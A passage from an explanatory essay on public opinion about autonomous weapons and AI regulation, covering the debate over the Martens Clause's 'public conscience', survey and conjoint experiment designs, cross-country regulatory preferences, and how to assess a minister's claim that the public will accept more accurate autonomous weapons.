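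In a longer version of the reply, Horowitz also questioned Carpenter's reading of the law. Horowitz argued that nothing in the clause limits the public conscience to moral beliefs, and that the line between moral and practical beliefs is unclear. Someone may want to protect civilians because killing them is wrong, or because a war that kills many of them loses legitimacy. People can weigh harms and benefits even when making a purely moral judgment, unless the clause requires them to ignore an action's consequences.

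Carpenter responded in the comments that the law of war already calls for commanders to weigh military necessity against humanitarian concerns. It refers to conscience where the rules are unclear, and conscience means what people think is moral rather than merely useful. Carpenter accepted that, for other reasons, such as the lack of surveys outside the United States, it might be too early to invoke the clause.

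### What an experiment could settle

Research could test several parts of this dispute. A researcher could randomly assign people to read military reasons, humanitarian reasons or no reasons, with reasons both for and against the weapons. Half of each group would read about an autonomous weapon and the other half about a remote-controlled one. This would show how much each kind of reason changes opinion, and whether it changes views of autonomy or of weapons in general. A follow-up survey could show whether any change lasts.

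| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| How much do military reasons raise support? | Random assignment of reasons |
| Do civilian deaths or malfunctions lower it by more? | Random assignment of reasons |
| Do people see their objection as moral? | Questions about moral conviction, and reasons in people's own words |
| Does the public conscience include judgments about costs and benefits? | Legal and ethical argument |
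| Whose opinion counts, and how large a majority is enough? | Legal and ethical argument |

Horowitz's finding that opinion depends on context doesn't by itself defeat the campaigners' argument. Suppose opposition is 75% when people read no reasons and 60% when they read the best military reasons. A majority is opposed in both versions. If opposition instead falls from 55% to 40%, the same 15-point change eliminates the majority. An experiment can distinguish these cases, but it can't show that the clause requires a majority.

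The plain question Carpenter prefers also has a weakness. People who read no error rates tend to assume that autonomous drones make more mistakes, as the Boko Haram study found, so their answers mix moral views with guesses about performance. If people oppose the weapons only because of a wrong guess, correcting the guess doesn't require them to ignore their conscience. A fair test would give realistic figures for both weapons, including civilian deaths, and then ask what people think is right.

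The distinction between conscience and approval still seems important. Another reader on Duck of Minerva described an experiment in which a nuclear strike on a weapons laboratory in Syria was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Fifty-two percent of Americans were willing to approve it. Few lawyers would conclude from this that the public conscience permits such a strike, so a 52% majority against autonomous weapons can't by itself show that the public conscience forbids them.

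### Preferences about regulation

Researchers can also ask directly about rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg mentioned earlier, did this in December 2025 with at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals had three attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
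|---|---|
| Purpose of the rules | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms; strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities; technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level; international level |

Respondents compared three pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Before each set, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The text was meant to keep "innovation" from sounding more abstract than "safety". Respondents then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

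Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but those differences were only about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

The 12-point gap understates how often people chose the safety proposal when the two proposals had different purposes. The survey software never showed two identical proposals, so the two had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs and different purposes in the other 57%. Pairs with the same purpose contribute nothing to the gap, so among the other pairs it was about 12/0.57 = 21 points, which means people picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time. Like any such average, this 60% isn't the share of people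 who prefer safety.

Preferences about safety were similar in all three areas. In the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and firms, but they favored governments in policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest in warfare, perhaps because one country's weapons can threaten another.

The countries differed more:

| Attribute | Preferences by country |
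|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety in every country, though not significantly in China (p = 0.072) |
| Who develops the rules | Governments in China, Germany, the UK and the US; firms, slightly, in Brazil; no clear preference in India or South Africa |
| Where they apply | International in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK; national in China; no clear preference in the US |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that major powers' policies don't match what citizens want, and that the US approach is the worst match. This conclusion is well supported for safety, which Americans clearly favored over innovation, but weaker for international rules, on which they were divided. The country results also combine all three areas, so they don't show whether Americans would support a treaty on weapons.

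People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did and more on having governments make the rules. If officials mostly talk to people like themselves, they may underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

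The experiment didn't include autonomy. Someone who wants "safety" in warfare might have in mind a ban on autonomous weapons, better testing or protection against hackers. An experiment closer to the UN talks could use these attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| What the agreement requires | An operator approves each attack; an operator can stop any attack |
| Which weapons it covers | Only those that attack people; those that attack people or equipment |
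| Legal force | Binding; voluntary |
| Which major powers have joined | The United States, China and Russia; none of them |

The last attribute is there because respondents may assume that major powers would stay out of a binding agreement. If so, those who seem to dislike binding rules may actually fear that only other countries would keep the weapons. Respondents should rate each agreement and say whether they would prefer it to no agreement.

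### Whether officials respond to public opinion

Public preferences affect policy only if officials take them into account. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from an experiment by the political scientists Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo. They gave members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical decision about military force and varied whether the public supported it. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public was in favor, and they expected that defying the public would hurt them politically.

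Public opinion may constrain rules on autonomy less than it constrains decisions to use force. A military strike is a single visible decision that voters can punish at the next election, whereas rules on autonomy are technical, and few voters would notice if an army changed a drone's settings so that an operator no longer had to approve each attack. As Horowitz pointed out in 2016, most people pay little attention to the issue, so politicians may influence opinion more than they follow it. A widely reported accident could make people pay more attention.

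A treaty adds another obstacle, because public opinion in one country can't change another government's position. Even if voters in all 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted had persuaded their governments, any of the other members could have blocked the mandate in Geneva. Most Americans want a human to make the final decision to use lethal force, but their government opposed a binding treaty. It could promise human control without a treaty, so its opposition doesn't prove that it ignored them.

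Officials may also think the public has its facts wrong. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. The scenarios varied how Russia threatened NATO countries, and some included a system that would launch nuclear weapons automatically. Members of the public thought this system was more likely to cause an accidental launch than a threat without automation. Members of Parliament did not rate the two risks significantly differently. Surveys of politicians are usually small, so the two groups may disagree less than this suggests. But if politicians do think the fear of accidents is exaggerated, they may try to reassure people instead of changing the rules.

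The same experiments suggest a reason governments might want autonomy even if their citizens don't. There was some evidence, though not consistent across the three samples, that automated threats were more believable or more effective. A government that expects to gain from frightening its enemies has an incentive to automate that a survey of its own citizens' preferences wouldn't reveal.

### Reading a policy claim

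Suppose a defense minister says the public will accept autonomous weapons once they are more accurate than people. The closest evidence is the Boko Haram experiment, in which 62% of American respondents chose the autonomous drone when it was modestly less likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. We need to know several things before we can tell whether results like this support the minister.

A survey has to state what the autonomous weapon is more accurate than. In the experiment, the alternative was a remote-controlled drone. But if software can recognize targets better than a pilot, an army could also give the pilot that software, and together they might be at least as accurate as the autonomous drone. People who prefer the autonomous drone to an unaided pilot might not prefer it to a pilot with the software, so the survey should include both comparisons.

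Respondents also have to believe the accuracy figures. Suppose that 75% of people who believe the minister's figures approve of the weapon, compared with 35% of those who don't. If 40% believe the figures, overall approval is

> 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 35 = 51%

Approval may not reach 75% even if everyone is convinced, because many of the doubters may dislike the weapons for other reasons. Researchers could test how much persuasion raises approval by randomly giving some respondents stronger evidence, such as results from an independent trial.

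The survey should describe missions the army would carry out and the accuracy the army could achieve in each. A drone might be better than a pilot at recognizing tanks in a desert but worse at telling insurgents from farmers in a village. A survey that applies the desert error rate to the village would measure support for a weapon that doesn't exist. The minister therefore needs separate results for each mission.

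"The public" could mean several groups. For a decision about the US Army, a representative sample of Americans may be enough. An argument about the public conscience in international law needs responses from many countries, and it would be odd to leave out people who live where the weapons would be used. The researchers surveyed Americans about the Boko Haram scenario, which was set in Nigeria.

"Will accept" is also a prediction, so a single survey isn't enough. The minister needs to know whether people still approve months later, after hearing the opponents' arguments and after news of a mistake. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares AI with nuclear energy, where accidents and other prominent events have strongly affected what people want from regulation. People who approve because the error rate is low might stop approving after one widely reported attack on a school, even if the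 error rate stayed low.

Finally, acceptance has to mean approval, which the Boko Haram experiment didn't measure because respondents had to pick one of two options. For now, the minister could accurately say that in a June 2022 survey, most Americans chose an autonomous drone over a remote-controlled one for an attack on insurgents when told that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians by mistake.
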